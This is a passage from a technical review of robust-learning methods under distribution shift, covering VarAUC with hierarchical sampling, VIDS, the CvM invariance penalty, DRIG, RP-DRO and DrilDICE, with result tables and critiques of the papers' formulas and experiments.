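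Training then updates the network to reduce the average loss over the n environments plus a balancing penalty. In the paper's example, two of six classes belong to the minority and each environment contains three classes. Four of the 20 possible environments contain both minority classes, so the minority becomes the majority in one environment out of five.

Drawing whole classes makes the environments much more varied than drawing single examples would. With two classes and 20 pairs per class, an environment contains 40 pairs, but its mix of types depends on only two random draws. If 10% of classes are in the minority, the standard deviation of the minority's share is 21 percentage points. For 40 examples drawn independently, it would be less than five points.

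The penalty can be any from the previous section, including V-REx, the variance of the losses. Slavutsky and Benjamini argue that the contrastive loss is a poor guide to performance in this task, because many different-person pairs are easy to tell apart and their distances can change a lot without affecting any decision. Suppose same-person pairs are 0.1 apart in one environment and 0.2 apart in another, while all different-person pairs are more than 0.5 apart. With a margin of 0.5, the loss on same-person pairs is four times as large in the second environment, even though a distance threshold of 0.3 would classify every pair correctly in both.

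They therefore propose VarAUC, the variance of the AUC across environments. The exact AUC changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't use it. They replace it with a smooth version, the average over all combinations of a same-class pair and a different-class pair of

σ(β(d_different − d_same))

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and a larger β makes the rise steeper. In the example above, the exact AUC is 1 in both environments, so balancing it would leave the network alone.

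### How many environments a training step needs

The network can learn to tell two minority classes apart only if some environment contains both. If φ₀ is the probability that an environment contains no minority class and φ₁ the probability that it contains exactly one, the number of environments needed is

n ≈ log α / log(φ₀ + φ₁)

where α is the acceptable probability of having no environment with two minority classes. The developer has to guess the smallest minority worth protecting, but doesn't have to say what distinguishes it.

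The published formula for φ₁ appears to contain a misprint, with k where it should have k − 1. If M of the N classes are in the minority, the number of environments with exactly one minority class is M times the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 classes from the majority. For 100 classes, ten in the minority and k = 2, the printed formula gives 8.1, which can't be a probability, while the corrected one gives 0.18.

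Slavutsky and Benjamini seem to have used the correct formula in practice. If there are many classes and 10% are in the minority, an environment of two random classes contains only minority classes with a probability of about 0.01. A 50% chance of at least one such environment takes about 69 draws, and they used 68. A 95% chance would take about 298. Drawing 68 is adequate because each training step draws new environments, so 1,000 steps would include about 680 with only minority classes.

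Larger environments are more likely to contain at least two minority classes, but those classes make up a smaller share of the environment. With k = 2, an environment that contains two minority classes consists entirely of them. With k = 10, about 26% of environments contain at least two, but only one in 6,800 has more than half minority classes.

Hierarchical sampling doesn't make minority pairs more common on average. With k = 2, about 1% of different-class pairs come from two minority classes, the same proportion as when ordinary training chooses classes at random. Hierarchical sampling differs mainly in giving each class equal weight, however many images it has. Any further protection has to come from the penalty, which raises the AUC of environments where it is below average.

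### Results on simulated data, butterflies and faces

The simulations used the model above with extra coordinates containing only noise, and reversed the proportions of the two types between training and testing. The table shows the average AUC after the shift for three sizes of the minority in the training data.

| Method | 5% minority | 10% minority | 30% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.731 | 0.808 | 0.883 |
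| Hierarchical sampling alone | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.882 |
| With IRM | 0.724 | 0.806 | 0.880 |
| With CLOvE | 0.745 | 0.807 | 0.878 |
| With V-REx | 0.729 | 0.811 | 0.880 |
| With VarAUC | 0.767 | 0.838 | 0.881 |

VarAUC improved the AUC by three to four points when the minority was small and made no difference when it was 30%. It had almost no effect on unshifted data. Hierarchical sampling had no effect by itself, as expected from the argument about averages. The evidence on V-REx is inconsistent. Slavutsky and Benjamini describe it as clearly better than ERM, and significance tests for other versions of the simulation support this, but the averages in the table are almost identical to ERM's.

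An analysis of the learned weights found that VarAUC gave the majority's block less weight than the shared and minority blocks. But the analysis sums positive and negative weights, which can cancel, so it may understate how much the network uses some coordinates. If the network had stopped using the majority's block, its AUC on unshifted data would probably have fallen.

Slavutsky and Benjamini also ran two experiments on photographs. ETHEC contains 47,978 butterfly images, and the task is to tell whether two images show the same species. One of two families supplied 10% of the species in training and 90% in testing. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. About 5% of the people in training were blond, compared with 95% in testing. Every environment contained two classes, and each step used 200 environments for the butterflies and 150 for the faces. The p-values come from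 one-sided tests of whether each method beat ERM after the shift.

| Method | CelebA, no shift | CelebA, shifted | p | ETHEC, no shift | ETHEC, shifted | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.826 | 0.666 ± 0.001 | – | 0.869 | 0.786 ± 0.030 | – |
| IRM | 0.843 | 0.659 ± 0.087 | 0.61 | 0.879 | 0.795 ± 0.034 | 0.13 |
| CLOvE | 0.853 | 0.677 ± 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.888 | 0.800 ± 0.040 | 0.038 |
| V-REx | 0.834 | 0.676 ± 0.004 | < 0.0001 | 0.877 | 0.805 ± 0.033 | 0.038 |
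| VarAUC | 0.836 | 0.697 ± 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.872 | 0.838 ± 0.049 | 0.038 |

VarAUC did best after the shift on both datasets. It recovered 0.052 of the 0.083 that ERM lost on the butterflies, but only 0.031 of the 0.160 lost on the faces. The standard deviations are large compared with some of the gains, but the tests are paired, which removes some of the variation because all methods started from the same weights and used the same data splits. Slavutsky and Benjamini give the number of repetitions as five in one place and ten in another.

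Some of the improvement on faces probably did not come from balancing. Hierarchical sampling without a penalty also beat ERM on faces (p = 0.015), though not on butterflies (p = 0.77). All four penalties also raised the AUC on unshifted data, which suggests that the new procedure trained a somewhat better network in general.

The best evidence that the penalty works as intended is that, among the kinds of training pairs compared, VarAUC reduced the loss relative to ERM most clearly on pairs of different minority classes. The Gaussian model predicts that ERM will handle these pairs badly.

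### Choosing the penalty without data from the target

Many robust methods need information about the shift to choose their settings. DORO, for example, used group labels in the validation data. Slavutsky and Benjamini avoided this by constructing an artificial attribute. They computed the first principal component of the data, which is the direction in which the examples vary most, and treated the 10% of examples with the highest values as a minority. They then chose the settings most robust to a shift in this attribute, without using hair colour or butterfly family.

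This is a fairer test of performance under an unknown shift, and a developer could copy it. It assumes that a penalty suited to the artificial attribute will also suit the real one. In the simulations, at least, the best settings were nearly the same for all three minority sizes. All methods used the learning rate that was best for ERM, so if anything the tuning favoured ERM.

### Resampling to estimate uncertainty

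Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, instead use resampling in a method meant to make a model less certain about inputs for which its training data are a poor guide. They call the method Variational Inference under Distribution Shift (VIDS).

VIDS is a Bayesian method, so it works with a probability distribution over the model's parameters θ rather than a single best value. The distribution before seeing the labels is the prior, and the updated one is the posterior. If parameter values that are plausible under the posterior disagree about an input, the prediction is uncertain. In a standard Bayesian network, the prior doesn't depend on the test input x*. In VIDS, it does:

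p(θ | x₁, …, x_N, x*) ∝ exp( ∫ [Σᵢ log p(y | xᵢ, θ) + log p(y | x*, θ)] dy )

With two labels, the integral becomes a sum, and x* multiplies the prior by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to the first label at x*. This factor is 0.25 if p is 0.5 and about 0.01 if p is 0.99, so the prior favours parameters that make cautious predictions at x*. For an input similar to the training data, the labels largely determine the prediction and the factor matters little. For an unfamiliar input, very different parameters may fit the training data equally well, and the factor gives more weight to those whose predictions there are cautious.

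Slavutsky and Blei illustrate this with a logistic regression in which one feature is constant throughout the training data. Its coefficient is interchangeable with the intercept, so the data can't determine either one. When a test input has a new value of that feature, the prediction depends on how the effect is split between the two, and the prior changes in response to the input even though its label is unknown.

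To compute the posterior quickly, they first train a network in the ordinary way and fix everything except its last layer. A second network takes a summary of the training set and a test input, and outputs a normal distribution over the last layer's parameters. Training the second network requires test inputs as well as training sets. Slavutsky and Blei simulate both by drawing examples from the original data with replacement, a procedure known as the bootstrap. Each environment consists of a training set of n examples and a test set of m examples. The objective is

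Σ_ℓ 𝓛_ℓ + τ Var(𝓛₁, …, 𝓛_L)

where L is the number of environments and 𝓛_ℓ adds up, over the m test inputs, a score that is high when the posterior fits the simulated training set and stays close to the prior.

The published objective has a plus sign before the variance term, presumably a misprint for a minus sign. Because the algorithm maximises the objective, a plus sign would reward differences between environments instead of penalising them. The pseudocode omits the penalty altogether, and τ was 0.001 in every experiment.

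### Results for VIDS

Slavutsky and Blei compared VIDS with SNGP, DUE and DUL, three methods that increase uncertainty for inputs far from the training data or unlikely under its distribution. In a simulated regression, the training inputs ranged from 0 to 0.5 and the test inputs from 0 to 1. In a simulated classification task, inputs ranged from 0 to 1, but the training data excluded values between 0.3 and 0.7.

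| Method | Regression error | Classification accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS | 0.068 | 90.0% | 0.011 |
| DUL | 0.081 | 90.0% | 0.018 |
| DUE | 0.110 | 88.0% | 0.034 |
| SNGP | 0.488 | 84.4% | 0.099 |

VIDS was also the only method whose uncertainty had the right pattern. In the classification task, for example, it was least certain in the middle, where it had no training data.

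The six image experiments reversed a 90:10 split between training and testing. Three used CIFAR-10-C, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object with added distortions. Training used 5,000 images, of which 10% had blur or altered contrast, and 90% of the test images had the same distortion. The other three used CelebA and reversed the proportions of an attribute such as pale skin or heavy makeup. VIDS was the most accurate method in all six.

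The last three experiments used standard regression datasets on house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. Slavutsky and Blei divided each dataset into two clusters of similar inputs, trained mostly on the more spread-out cluster and tested mostly on the other. VIDS had the lowest average error on each dataset, though in some cases another method came close.

Slavutsky and Blei describe the tuning in two ways. In the main text, they say they chose settings by average performance on 50 simulated test sets of ten examples. In the appendix, they say that for the image experiments they used a separate shift of the same kind, such as a different distortion. The second procedure avoids the shift used in the final test, but it requires the developer to know roughly what sort of shift to expect.

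### The coverage guarantee

Slavutsky and Blei justify resampling with a theorem. It assumes that the inputs are sorted into a finite number of bins, and that every bin that occurs in the test distribution also occurs in the training data. For any tolerance, there is then a subset size m and a number of subsets L for which at least one subset of the training data is likely to be within that tolerance of the test distribution. Distance is measured as the sum over bins of the absolute difference in probability.

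The theorem is correct, but the number of subsets can be enormous. Suppose that B makes up 10% of the training data and 90% of the test data. The probability that a random subset of ten examples contains exactly nine from B is

10 × 0.1⁹ × 0.9 = 0.000000009

or nine in a billion. A 95% chance of finding at least one such subset takes about 330 million draws. Accepting any subset with at least eight examples from B reduces this to about eight million. The general bound in the proof, which has to cover every case, asks for about 16 billion.

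Larger subsets make the problem worse. With 20 examples, the probability of matching the test mix exactly is about 1.5 in ten quadrillion. The CIFAR experiments used ten environments per step for 25 steps, which gives 250 simulated test sets of 20 examples each. The chance that distorted images formed a majority in at least one of them is about one in 5,600. The highest number of distorted images in any set would typically have been six or seven out of 20, far below the 90% in the real test set.

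The simulated training sets varied even less. They contained 5,000 examples for CIFAR and 1,000 for CelebA. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation of the minority's share is less than one percentage point.

Even if a matching subset appeared, one environment among 330 million would have almost no effect on an objective that averages over environments and penalises their variance. The theorem would be more useful for a method that minimised the loss on the worst environment, because a single subset could then determine the solution.

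Without the variance penalty, grouping the test inputs into environments doesn't change the average objective for VIDS. Each test input contributes its own term to the score, and the score doesn't use the simulated test set's labels. On average, 20 inputs drawn as a set therefore contribute the same as 20 inputs drawn one at a time from the original data. If the code follows the printed pseudocode, VIDS never trains for a shifted test distribution.

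Hierarchical sampling of two classes achieves coverage much more easily, because 1% of environments consist entirely of a 10% minority class. But sampling without a penalty provides the same coverage and didn't help in the simulations or on the butterflies, so coverage doesn't explain the gains of either method.

### More plausible explanations

For hierarchical sampling, the most likely explanation is that the penalty gives extra weight to classes that are hard for the network to tell apart. This only requires minority classes to be harder than average, so that environments containing them tend to have a lower AUC. No environment has to resemble the test population. If so, the method is closer to DRO over classes than to training on a simulation of the future shift, and it resembles the chi-squared penalty that results from balancing losses over independent subsamples.

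*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) argues that a variance penalty can shape a representation only if the inputs help to predict which environment they came from. Its experiments used environments that met this condition, such as batches of gas-sensor readings. Random subsets do not meet it, because membership is random and the inputs reveal almost nothing about it. The link with chi-squared DRO shows that a penalty can still have an effect in this case, but it acts on hard examples rather than on features that distinguish the environments.

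Like joint DRO, such a penalty responds to noisy labels. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) avoids this by reweighting the inputs directly.

The prior is a more likely explanation for VIDS's results than the simulated environments. Both simulated tasks included test inputs in regions with no training data. In the regression, half the test inputs were above 0.5, and no subset of the training data can contain such a value. VIDS still did better than the competing methods, which resampling can't explain. A prior that lowers confidence for unfamiliar inputs could explain the better uncertainty estimates, though it's less obvious why it would improve accuracy.

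The variance penalty may have contributed a little, even with τ at only 0.001, because each environment's score is a sum over thousands of terms and can vary a great deal. The CelebA settings are ten environments, 1,000 training examples and 20 test inputs. If the log-likelihoods of individual examples have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the prior is ignored, the score has a standard deviation of about 20 × 0.5 × √1,000, or 316. With the sign corrected, an environment one standard deviation worse than average would get about 7% more weight. The variation in this calculation comes entirely from which examples land in the simulated training set, so the penalty would again act on hard examples.

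Differences in training are another possible explanation. After ordinary training, VIDS took 25 further steps on CIFAR, while DUE took 25,000 and SNGP took 100,000. Step counts aren't directly comparable across methods, but the experiments on group DRO showed that early stopping can change a network's performance on rare groups.

The preprint on VIDS doesn't include an ablation, which would help to separate these explanations by removing one component at a time. It is therefore unclear how much the prior, the resampling and the penalty each contributed. Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026) have since developed a method in which a balancing term follows from the structure of the probabilistic model, so the developer doesn't have to add it separately.

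### Missing comparisons

The experiments on real data used only constructed shifts, usually made by reversing the proportions of two groups. The minority group always made up 5% or 10% of the training data. Resampling can't create a group that is missing from the data, and the simulations suggest that it adds little once the minority reaches 30%. The evidence that it helps is therefore limited to groups that are small but present. Slavutsky and Benjamini also tested only attributes with two values, and leave shifts in several correlated attributes to future work.

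Neither paper compares its method with DRO or group DRO. Slavutsky and Benjamini explain that existing DRO methods assume the same classes in training and testing, so they can't be applied directly to zero-shot learning. This rules out methods that reweight a fixed list of classes in anticipation of their future frequencies. DRO could still be applied to pairs because, as Slavutsky and Benjamini point out, verification always has the same two labels, "same" and "different". For example, CVaR could focus on the fraction of training pairs with the highest loss, without group labels.

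Two more comparisons would be especially informative. The first would keep hierarchical sampling but maximise the AUC of the worst environment in each step, to test whether balancing is better than worst-case training on the same environments. The second would give group DRO the true hair-colour or family labels, to measure how much performance a developer loses by not knowing the groups.

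## Simulated environments made by reweighting the covariates

Random subsamples differ in their labels as well as their inputs. In the earlier example, every patient has the same recorded input and 30% have a disease, so no covariate shift is possible. Yet at least half the patients are ill in about 15% of random subsamples of ten. A balancing penalty responds to these chance differences. Weighting examples by a function of their inputs avoids the problem in the population.

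### Why these weights preserve P(Y|X)

Let w(x) be a non-negative weight that averages one over the training distribution. The reweighted distribution gives the pair (x, y) probability w(x)P(x, y). Summing over y shows that it gives x probability w(x)P(x). The new conditional probability of y is therefore

w(x)P(x, y) / (w(x)P(x)) = P(y|x)

for every x with a positive weight. A weight that also depended on y wouldn't cancel.

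The proof applies to a weight function fixed in advance. Weights chosen using the losses could still concentrate on examples with noisy labels. Marginal DRO limits this by making the weights smooth, and another option is to make them depend on a single number.

### Environments based on the model's own predictions

Linying Yang, Cyrill Scheidegger, Xinwei Shen and Peter Bühlmann take the second approach in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*. Their method is for regression with one dataset and no group labels. The weight on each example depends only on the model's prediction g(x), not on a known target distribution as in importance weighting. If the model predicts house prices, one environment might contain mostly houses with low predicted prices.

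Write m(t) for the mean squared error among examples with prediction t:

m(t) = E[(Y − g(X))² | g(X) = t]

These weights change how common each prediction is but not m(t), so the error in each environment is a weighted average of m(t). The error is the same under all such weights exactly when m is constant, because if m varies, putting more weight on predictions with above-average error raises the overall error.

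It is impossible to check every weighting, but it is enough to check, for each threshold s, the environment containing only the examples with predictions up to s. If the error in two of these environments equals the overall error, so does the error on the examples with predictions between the two thresholds. If this holds for every interval, however narrow, m is constant.

The method combines the thresholds into one balancing penalty, named after the Cramér–von Mises (CvM) distance between two distributions:

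T(g) = E_s[ ( E[(Y − g(X))² 1{g(X) ≤ s}] − MSE × P(g(X) ≤ s) )² ]

Here MSE is the overall mean squared error, 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and s follows the distribution of the model's predictions. If we sort the examples from lowest to highest prediction and keep a running total of their squared errors, the total rises in a straight line when the error doesn't depend on the prediction. T is the average squared gap between the running total and that line.

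Suppose the mean squared error is 1 in the lower half of the predictions and 3 in the upper half, so the overall error is 2. The lower half contributes 0.5 to that total, whereas the straight line is at 1 by the halfway point. Averaging the squared gap over all thresholds gives T = 1/12, or about 0.083.

Training minimises the mean squared error plus λT(g). For neural networks, the method replaces the indicator 1{·} with a smooth logistic function, much as VarAUC does.

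### A worst case that depends on the model

Linying Yang and colleagues prove that this objective is a form of DRO. Let u be the rank of an example's prediction, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and consider weights of the form 1 + h(u) − ∫h, where h(1) = 0. Then

E[(Y − g(X))²] + λT(g) = max over h of { E_h[(Y − g(X))²] − (1/(4λ)) ∫ h′(u)² du }

where E_h is the expectation under the weights. A chi-squared penalty charges for the size of the weights, whereas this one charges for how steeply they change with rank. In the example with errors of 1 and 3, setting λ = 2 gives worst-case weights that rise smoothly from 0.5 on the lowest prediction to 1.5 on the highest. The reweighted error is 2.33, or 2.17 after the charge.

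If λ exceeds 4 in this example, the lowest predictions get negative weights, as can happen with V-REx. The objective is then only an upper bound on the penalised worst case over real populations.

Unlike ordinary DRO, which tests every model on the same set of distributions, this method reweights the data by the model's own predictions, so the set changes with the model. A model can therefore have a higher objective than its rival even if it is more accurate at every input. The method also can't help in the two-input example, because a model that outputs a single number for all inputs gives A and B the same prediction, so weights based on that prediction can't separate them.

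### Recovering the causal prediction function

The method has a second purpose, which is to find a prediction rule that relies on the causes of Y and not on its effects. Assume that

Y = g₀(X) + ε

where g₀ uses only the direct causes of Y, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of g₀(X). The other inputs may include effects of Y. The error of g₀ is ε, whose mean square is the same at every prediction, so T(g₀) = 0.

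Other functions may also have T = 0, so the theory needs an orthogonality condition, E[g(X)ε] = 0 for every such function g. The mean squared error of g is then Var(ε) + E[(g₀(X) − g(X))²], which is smallest when g = g₀. As λ grows, the solution approaches g₀. The condition excludes invariant functions that predict Y more accurately by using information about the noise, which variables caused by Y usually contain. The condition can fail when X and Y have a hidden common cause, and it can't be tested with data from one distribution.

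The method fails when the data are jointly Gaussian. The residual of the least-squares prediction is then independent of the inputs, so this prediction has zero penalty and the lowest possible error. The method therefore returns it for every λ, even if the prediction relies on effects of Y. Gaussian noise alone does not cause this failure.

The two purposes concern different shifts. The worst-case result covers reweightings that preserve P(Y|X), so the best prediction under any of them is still E[Y|X], which uses effects of Y whenever they are informative. The causal function does better only under a conditional shift that changes how those effects depend on Y.

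### When the noise varies with the prediction

The assumption of equal noise is restrictive. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y equals X plus noise with variance 1 when X is below 0.5 and 3 when X is above 0.5. The prediction g(x) = x is the best one at every input, but its error depends on the prediction and its penalty is 1/12.

Subtracting √2 from every prediction for inputs below 0.5 adds 2 to the squared error there, which makes the error 3 throughout and the penalty zero. In another case of levelling down, this distorted model has a lower objective than the correct one once λ exceeds 12, although it is worse for half the inputs and better for none.

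Uneven noise is common. For a yes-or-no label, correctly predicting a probability of p gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. The correct predictor therefore violates the invariance in most classification problems.

For misspecified models, Linying Yang and colleagues prove that as λ grows, the method approaches the most accurate function with constant m, which may not be unique. This function can still predict poorly. In the example, every function with constant m is less accurate than the correct prediction. They also turn the penalty into a statistical test of whether m is constant for a given model. Rejection can mean that the model relies on effects of Y, or only that the noise is uneven.

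### Simulations with a single training distribution

In the first simulation, X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect:

Y = 2X₁ + ε and X₂ = 0.5Y + noise

Both noise terms have two separate peaks, which avoids the Gaussian case. The test shifts change only how X₂ depends on Y. The table shows the mean squared error of linear models trained on 2,000 examples, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Method | No shift | X₂ = −0.5Y + noise | X₂ = Y + 3 × noise | X₂ = −Y + noise |
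|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.86 | 9.17 | 8.93 | 13.86 |
| CvM penalty, λ = 10⁶ | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Causal function | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4.01 |

The penalty recovered the causal function almost exactly from one distribution, but it increased error by 40% when nothing shifted. All three shifts are conditional, so these results are evidence that the penalty recovers g₀, but they do not test robustness to covariate shift.

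The second simulation was harder. The causal function was curved, each of the two inputs mixed a cause of Y with an effect, and the model was a small neural network. The shifts again reversed the effect's dependence on Y or tripled its noise. The last column is the root-mean-square distance between the fitted and causal functions. The results are averages over 50 repetitions.

| λ | No shift | Reversed | Tripled noise | Strongly reversed | Distance from g₀ |
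|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.50 | 3.06 | 2.41 | 5.01 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 2.39 | 1.19 | 4.08 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 1.07 | 1.95 | 1.24 | 3.01 | 0.41 |
| 5,000 | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.58 | 2.30 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 1.67 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 2.64 | 0.80 |

The causal function has an error of about 1 in every column, and no setting came close to that under all the shifts. The worst-case error was lowest at λ = 5,000, where the model was nearly as far from the causal function as ERM was, so some of the robustness must come from something other than finding the right function. Linying Yang and colleagues suggest that a very large λ lets chance variation in the estimated penalty outweigh accuracy. Their theory suggests that λ should grow roughly with the square root of the sample size, but it doesn't give a value for a particular dataset.

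### Comparison with methods that use observed environments

Two earlier methods use real differences between environments to protect against conditional shifts. *Anchor regression* (2018) requires an outside variable, called an anchor, that influences the system. It gives a weight of γ to the part of the squared error that the anchor can predict. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, and larger values discourage errors that vary with the anchor.

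Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb introduced Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG) in *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023). DRIG compares a reference environment, which has loss L₀, with environments in which something has intervened on the system:

minimise over f: L₀ + γ Σₑ ωₑ(Lₑ − L₀)

The weights ωₑ add up to one, so γ = 1 gives the pooled loss. A large enough γ gives the reference environment a negative weight, as in MM-REx. For linear systems, the objective equals the worst-case loss over interventions of limited strength in the directions that the environments reveal. These interventions can change P(Y|X).

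The CvM penalty also has a version for observed environments, eCvM, which computes the penalty within each environment and averages the results. The error must be constant across predictions within an environment, but its level can differ between environments. A uniformly noisier environment therefore doesn't cause the levelling down that occurs with V-REx. Differences between environments can also replace the orthogonality condition if they expose every non-causal function.

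Linying Yang and colleagues compared these methods by adding a weak anchor to the equation for X₂ in the linear simulation. The worst error over the three shifts was 13.85 for ERM, 12.68 for DRIG, 6.56 for anchor regression, 4.22 for CvM (which ignored the anchor) and 4.11 for eCvM. Adding DRIG to eCvM did not change its worst error.

This design provides little information that the older methods can use. Even with unlimited data, anchor regression would give X₂ a coefficient of about 0.22 at γ = 100, the largest value tested. DRIG would have the same solution in that case, so its larger error probably comes from noise in the estimated differences between environments.

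### Gene knockdowns

The experiment on real data used RPE1 Perturb-seq data, which record gene activity in individual human cells after researchers suppress, or "knock down", a chosen gene. The task was to predict the activity of the gene EIF1 from that of nine other genes with a linear model. The training data contained 11,485 control cells and 1,865 cells from ten knockdowns. The test data came from 50 knockdowns of other genes, chosen because least squares trained on the control cells did worst on them.

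Linying Yang and colleagues varied the number of knockdowns available in training, using about 5,000 cells each time. The table gives the mean squared error in the worst test environment, averaged over 20 random draws. The "CvM or eCvM" column shows CvM, which uses only the control cells, in the row with no knockdowns and eCvM in the other rows.

| Training knockdowns | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | CvM or eCvM | DRIG with eCvM |
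|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.662 | 0.729 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

The penalty reduced the worst error by a third even without any observed environments, as the first row shows. Additional knockdowns barely improved eCvM but helped DRIG enough that it overtook eCvM with five knockdowns. The combined method did best whenever knockdowns were available, but its lead over DRIG was small with seven or ten.

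These are best-case figures, because every method used the settings with the lowest worst-case error on the test data. This probably favours the combined method most, since it had more settings to choose. It matters less for the first row, where the best λ was always 10⁵ or 10⁶ and an even larger value gave almost the same error.

The experiment also doesn't show why the penalty helped. A linear model may be too simple for these data, in which case the penalty could have corrected a poor fit without identifying the causes of EIF1. One of the ten training knockdowns targeted EIF1 itself, which may violate the assumptions behind eCvM. Linying Yang and colleagues kept it to match the earlier DRIG experiment and describe the analysis as a stress test.

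### Weights learned by a second network

The CvM penalty fixes the form of the weights in advance. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, instead train a second neural network, the adversary, to find weights that make the classifier do badly. An earlier method, which *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) describes, used a generative model of the worst-case distribution, but this was slow and hard to tune. The newer method, RP-DRO, only needs the ratio r between the worst-case and training densities:

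minimise over θ: max over ψ of E[r_ψ(X, Y) ℓ_θ(X, Y)] − τ E[r_ψ log r_ψ], with E[r_ψ] = 1

Here θ and ψ are the parameters of the classifier and the adversary. The second term is a KL penalty, and a larger τ keeps the weights closer to one. For each batch of examples, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The classifier computes its loss on each example.
2. The adversary gives each example a score. The algorithm exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum to obtain weights.
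3. The classifier takes a gradient step to reduce the weighted loss, while the adversary takes one to increase it, less the penalty.

Michel and colleagues tested RP-DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, BiasedSST and FDCL18. BiasedSST contains film reviews, and those with the word "So," added are usually labelled positive. FDCL18 contains tweets that the model must classify as hateful, abusive, normal or spam, with groups based on label and dialect. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in per cent. Only group DRO used group labels.

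| Method | BiasedSST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.1 / 2.2 | 81.6 / 19.6 | 89.2 / 68.3 | 95.9 / 40.3 |
| DRO with a KL ball | 92.5 / 28.1 | 81.2 / 17.5 | 90.5 / 72.2 | 95.7 / 43.3 |
| RP-DRO | 86.6 / 50.7 | 76.6 / 53.5 | 90.2 / 73.5 | 93.1 / 55.8 |
| Group DRO | 77.9 / 67.7 | 72.4 / 55.2 | 89.1 / 85.6 | 92.6 / 89.2 |

RP-DRO nearly matched group DRO on the tweets but was far behind it on the images. Some of RP-DRO's advantage over ERM may come from how the experimenters chose when to stop training. In a separate test of batch sizes on BiasedSST, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 33.0% and RP-DRO's was at most 44.2%, a much smaller gap than in the table.

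RP-DRO was also less sensitive to label noise than ordinary DRO, probably because a network tends to give similar weights to similar examples. When Michel and colleagues replaced 10% of the BiasedSST labels with random ones, average accuracy fell by about 20 points for the ordinary DRO methods and about 5 for RP-DRO.

They also found that worst-group accuracy fell on a small artificial problem when the adversary took several steps for each classifier step. RP-DRO therefore works best when the adversary doesn't fully solve the maximisation, so the formal objective only partly explains its robustness.

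The adversary's weights depend on labels as well as inputs, so they don't preserve P(Y|X), even though Michel and colleagues argue that a useful uncertainty set often has to be limited to covariate shifts. Giving the adversary only x would preserve P(Y|X) and turn RP-DRO into a neural version of marginal DRO. Unlike the CvM penalty, an adversary can pick out groups that the classifier's predictions don't separate, but it requires training a second network.

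### Copying an expert's actions

In some problems, the developer knows which input distributions are possible. Behavioural cloning trains an agent to copy an expert. The input is the situation, or state, and the label is the expert's action. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, reweighting the states doesn't change the correct labels.

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduce DrilDICE in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*. DrilDICE limits the worst case to state distributions that some policy could produce, so the frequency of each state must be consistent with how often an agent starts there or arrives from another state. It also penalises distance from the training data.

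DrilDICE was tested on simulated robots, with the expert's data resampled to change how common certain states or actions were. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100, DrilDICE had the highest average in 17 of 18 settings, with five runs each. In one setting for a walking robot, ordinary behaviour cloning scored 22.9, DRO without the consistency constraint scored 45.1, and DrilDICE scored 73.7.

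As a control, Seo and colleagues reversed the objective so that it favoured states where the agent already did well. This version did worse than ordinary cloning in all 18 robot settings, which suggests that the worst-case weights matter. But in a simpler task, finding a path through four rooms, the reversed version did almost as well as DrilDICE. When the training data overrepresented one room, the average score in the worst quarter of attempts was 55.3 for ordinary cloning, 76.8 for the reversed version and 80.2 for DrilDICE. Most of DrilDICE's gain over ordinary cloning in this task probably came from limiting the weights to possible state distributions.

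## Simulated environments that contain new examples

Resampling and reweighting can't create inputs that are missing from the training data, such as the sequences that would have corrected Zhou and colleagues' digit network. To add them, a developer has to alter training examples, run a simulator or sample from a generative model.

Nobody has observed the label of a new input, so the developer must assume that the method used to create the input also gives it the right label. Rotating an image by a few degrees rarely changes what it shows, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. The new inputs also have to resemble the ones the model will receive later. Recoloured photographs may prepare a model for different lighting, but probably not for a different camera angle.

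### Moving training examples to raise the loss

DRO over a Wasserstein ball already involves new inputs, because the distributions in the ball come from moving training examples. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed radius with a penalty γ on distance:

minimise over f: max over Q of { E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − γ W(Q, P) }

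Here P is the training distribution and W is the Wasserstein distance. The maximum over distributions splits into a separate search for each training example z, and the objective becomes the average over the training data of

φ(z) = max over z′ of { ℓ(f, z′) − γ c(z, z′) }

Konti and colleagues ran the same search within groups. The cost c(z, z′) allows only the inputs to move, as in the marginal version of the ball.

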